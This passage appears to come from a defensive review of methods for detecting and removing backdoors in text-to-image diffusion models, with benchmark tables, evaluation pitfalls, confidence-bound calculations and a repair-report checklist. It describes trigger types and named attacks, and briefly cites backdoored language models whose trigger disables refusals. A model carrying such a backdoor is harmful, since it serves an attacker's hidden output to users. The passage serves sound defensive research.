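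For a text trigger, the owner usually needs to catch a triggered prompt first. NDDL and NaviT2I are better suited to this than T2IShield if the backdoor might change only part of the image. T2IShield also relies on the attention maps of different words becoming alike. In the visual examples in *BackdoorDM*, this happened under VillanDiffusion's text version but not under EvilEdit, which is another reason to be careful with T2IShield.

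Once the owner has a triggered prompt, the choice of defence depends on whether another model generates the correct image for it. If one does, TNC-Detox can repair the suspect model without locating the trigger. Otherwise the owner has to find the trigger words and edit the model. ReFACT is the better choice for a single character or word, but UCE did better on the only sentence-length trigger that both have been tested on. For an object-replacement backdoor, the edit should redirect the triggered phrase to another phrase with the same meaning, not to an empty prompt.

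Suppose a company fine-tuned SDXL on product photographs it no longer has, and a customer complains that the prompt "a beautiful dog on a beach" produces a zebra. The company can't recreate the model, but it has the weights and, from the complaint, a triggered prompt. If an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion produces a dog from the same prompt, TNC-Detox is the natural choice. The company should also check that the repaired model can still generate images of its products.

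The table compares the main approaches. The search and editing times for ReFACT and UCE come from Wang and colleagues, who measured them on an RTX 3080. The FID figures come from different studies, so they are only a rough guide to how much each approach reduces image quality.

| Route | Needs | Assumes | Costs | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct and prune (Diff-Cleanse) | Weights; control of the starting noise | One fixed noise pattern that makes the images alike | About 45 minutes for a small model; FID up about 3 to 4 points | Deletes 1% to 2% of channels and retrains the rest |
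| Locate and edit (ReFACT) | Weights; a triggered prompt | The trigger is a character or word, and the search finds it | About 39 seconds to search and 63 to edit; clean FID almost unchanged | One matrix in the text encoder |
| Locate and edit (UCE) | Weights; a triggered prompt | The search finds the trigger | About 39 seconds to search and 5 to edit; clean FID up 5 to 89 points | Cross-attention matrices |
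| Unlearn a known trigger (SKD-CAG) | Weights; at least part of the trigger | The prompt keeps its meaning without the trigger | A training run | Denoising network |
| Match a second model (TNC-Detox) | Weights; a triggered prompt; a reference model | The reference model draws the prompt correctly | About 3 minutes on a data-centre GPU; clean FID up 4 to 8 points on three of four models | Denoising network |
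| Rewrite prompts (PEPPER) | Prompts only | The new wording doesn't activate the backdoor | A language-model call per prompt; FID up 8 to 10 points on long prompts | The prompt; the backdoor stays in the file |

Computing time rarely matters when choosing between ReFACT and UCE. Locating a trigger and removing it with ReFACT takes about as long as generating seven images on the same graphics card. UCE saves less than a minute, too little to justify using it if it damages the model's ordinary images.

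### Pruning and editing have not met in a published test

A direct comparison would mean repairing copies of the same backdoored model, some by pruning and others by editing, then measuring how much of the backdoor and of the image quality remains. No such comparison for image generators has turned up. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* covers nine attacks and four defences, but it tests each defence only on the kind of trigger it was built for. It tests Elijah and TERD on noise triggers in small CIFAR-10 models, and T2IShield and the text changes of Chew and colleagues on text triggers in Stable Diffusion v1.5. It describes Diff-Cleanse but doesn't run it, and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, still has four defences.

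The results are much less favourable than those in the defences' own papers. For attacks whose target is one fixed picture, a successful repair should raise the mean squared error (MSE) from that picture and leave the FID about the same. The post-defence values below are the original scores plus the changes *BackdoorDM* reports.

| Attack | Defence | MSE before | MSE after | FID before | FID after |
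|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 0.02 | 0.36 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 0.07 | 0.11 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
| VillanDiffusion, noise version | Elijah | 0.03 | 0.16 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| Invisible noise trigger | Elijah | 0.10 | 0.10 | 58.2 | 18.9 |
| VillanDiffusion, text version | T2IShield | 0.00 | 0.16 | 28.8 | 64.6 |
| VillanDiffusion, text version | Text changes | 0.00 | 0.08 | 28.8 | 138.8 |

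Elijah clearly worked on BadDiffusion. On the invisible trigger, it greatly improved the model's ordinary images but left the triggered output as close to the target as before. An owner who judged that repair by FID would wrongly think it had gone very well.

The benchmark also tests five backdoors that turn a dog into a cat. GPT-4o, which can answer questions about pictures, judges the images for these backdoors. Clean accuracy is the share of details from a clean prompt that appear in the image. For "three black dogs running on the beach", GPT-4o checks for a dog, three dogs, three black dogs and a beach, so an image with one brown dog on a beach scores 50%.

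| Attack | ASR before | ASR after T2IShield | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after T2IShield | ASR after text changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 100% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 0% | 83.9% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Personalisation, textual inversion | 88.7% | 0% | 84.3% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Personalisation, DreamBooth | 51.3% | 0% | 70.9% | 0% | – |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% | 45.0% |

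T2IShield has an ASR of zero, but its clean accuracy is also exactly zero on all five models. Even images unrelated to the prompts would sometimes show the requested person or beach by chance, so this score suggests blank or ruined images, or an evaluation that failed to run properly. The paper doesn't explain it. Either way, these results are no evidence that T2IShield repairs object-replacement backdoors.

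The last column is a poor test of Chew and colleagues' method. According to its list of settings, *BackdoorDM* used only synonym replacement and left out the step that turns foreign characters into Latin ones, which was designed for Rickrolling's trigger.

*BackdoorDM* provides some indirect evidence on how well pruning would work against text triggers. It compares how strongly individual neurons react to triggered and clean inputs. In a BadDiffusion model, a few neurons reacted far more to the triggered noise, mainly at the start of the run. In a copy of Stable Diffusion with a personalisation backdoor, the differences were spread more evenly across neurons, although some stood out later in the run. If this holds for other text backdoors, pruning 1% or 2% of the channels may not be enough to remove them. The comparison covers only the first few layers examined in each model, so it can't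 predict the result, but it is a reason to test pruning on text backdoors.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li et al., 2025) provides a toolkit of seven mitigation techniques for language models, which should make it easier to run several defences on the same model.

### How a failed repair can pass its test

A low ASR may only mean that the model has stopped working. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests five kinds of pruning on backdoored language models. On a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, unstructured pruning of the full model cut the ASR to about 2%, but left the model scoring about 0.30 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 0.25. Damaging the model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. On a backdoor that changes the sentiment of the output, structured pruning at 50% lowered the ASR from 46% to 26% and the MMLU score from 0.58 to 0.44. In some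 cases this backdoor became stronger as the model got worse.

The owner can check the repair by measuring quality on clean and triggered prompts, before and after it. For triggered prompts, the owner can compare the images with those from the same prompts without the trigger, as Wang and colleagues do, or with a reference model's images. For an object-replacement backdoor, the owner also has to check that the original object appears again. *BackdoorDM* has a score for how much of a triggered prompt still appears in the image, but the score excludes the replaced object, so an image of an empty beach would get a full score for "a beautiful dog on a beach".

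Good image quality, however, is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tests pruning on a diffusion model that generates molecules. The defence deletes the neurons that are least active on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. With 20% of the neurons deleted, 97% of the molecules generated without the trigger were chemically valid, the same as before pruning, and the attack still worked 67% of the time. With 30% deleted, the attack worked 54% of the time and validity had dropped to 86%. An owner who stopped pruning when quality began to drop would have left a backdoor that still worked more than half the time.

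Testing with the wrong trigger can also make a repair look better than it is. An owner who has reconstructed a noise trigger has only the reconstruction to test with, and the repaired model may stop responding to that pattern but still respond to others. The owner should therefore run the search again on the repaired model, from several random starting patterns and preferably with a second method. For a text trigger, the owner should try synonyms, similar spellings and longer prompts that contain the trigger.

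The choice of sampler can also hide a backdoor. In *BackdoorDM*, before any repair, the BadDiffusion model's MSE was 0.02 with the DDPM sampler and 0.36 with DDIM. Elijah's repair also raised it to 0.36. Someone who attacked the model with DDPM and tested the repair with DDIM would get the same figure whether or not the repair had worked. To avoid this, the owner should confirm that the trigger works before the repair and keep the sampler, number of steps and prompts the same afterwards. It is also worth repeating the test with every sampler the model will use.

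Some backdoors return when the owner trains the model further, as Jiang and colleagues saw after unstructured pruning. The owner can test for this by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on clean data, for at least as long as they expect to train the model later, and measuring the ASR again. This test also matters for edited models, since later training can change the edited matrices.

Finally, the model may contain a second backdoor. An edit to "latte" is unlikely to disable a backdoor that responds to an invisible character, and the model would still pass every test with "latte". The owner should run the full detection process on the repaired model as if it were a new download, and a company should keep screening prompts.

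### What the percentages allow

It is tempting to combine the published success rates for finding and removing triggers. Li and colleagues found that T2IShield's search recovered all the words of a sentence trigger in about 74% of triggered prompts, and Wang and colleagues report that ReFACT neutralises 99% of the attacks once the trigger is known. Multiplying the two gives

$$0.74 \times 0.99 \approx 0.73,$$

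so about 73% of the sentence triggers would be repaired. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from different studies. (The T2IShield paper's own figure for localisation, 86.4%, is an F1 score, so it can't take the place of the 74%.)

The figure is probably much too high, because the 99% comes from tests on single characters and short words or tags. When *Backdoor Sentinel* tested ReFACT on a sentence trigger, the attack still worked 74.5% of the time. The edit therefore stopped only 25.5% of attacks, which lowers the product to 0.74 × 0.255, or 19%. NDDL's search recovered 89% of sentence triggers, and UCE reduced the attack success rate to 0.1% on the sentence trigger in *Backdoor Sentinel*, so combining the two gives about 89%. For sentence triggers, the choice of edit matters more than the choice of search.

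An owner can test the answer from a search before accepting it. Deleting the suspected words from the prompt should make the target disappear, and adding them to a clean prompt should make it appear. The first test catches wrong words and the second catches incomplete triggers, and both require only a few images. If these tests reject every wrong answer and the owner tries a second triggered prompt after a rejection, the chance of finding the whole trigger sentence with T2IShield rises from 74% to $1 - 0.26^2$, or about 93%, assuming the errors are independent.

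The other calculation concerns how much a clean test result proves. Suppose the owner runs 100 triggered prompts through the repaired model and never sees the target. If the backdoor still worked with probability $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

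The true rate may therefore still be about 3%. After $n$ trials without a success, the upper limit on the rate is approximately $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 such trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. At a rate of 3%, a service that receives 1,000 triggered prompts a day would produce 30 of the attacker's images every day.

The trials also have to be independent, and 100 images from one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts. The TWIST tests, for example, used 500 images but only 50 prompt templates. If the backdoor either always or never worked with a given template, those 500 images would amount to 50 trials, and the upper limit would be about 6% instead of 0.6%. The limit also rises if the classifier that checks the images misses some targets. If it recognises the target only 80% of the time, 100 trials without a detection give an upper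 limit of about 3.7%.

For an ordinary target such as a horse, the owner should compare the repaired model's rate with a clean model's instead of expecting zero.

### What a repair report should state

Someone who receives a repaired model can't judge the repair from "ASR: 0%". A useful report gives:

- **The file:** its source and its checksum before and after the repair, so that others can tell which version they have.
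- **The evidence of a backdoor:** the triggered prompt, trigger words or reconstructed pattern, with examples of the images it produced.
- **The repair:** the method and its main settings, such as the share of channels deleted, the replacement text or the reference model.
- **The attack tests:** the ASR before and after, the number of trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence, and whether the trigger was the real one or a reconstruction. The prompts, the sampler, the number of steps and the way of judging the images belong here too.
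- **The quality tests:** results for clean and triggered prompts before and after the repair, what the images were compared with, and whether any replaced object has returned.
- **The follow-up tests:** the ASR after further fine-tuning and the results of a new search on the repaired model.
- **The gaps:** the kinds of trigger that the search could not have found, such as noise triggers if the owner tested only prompts.
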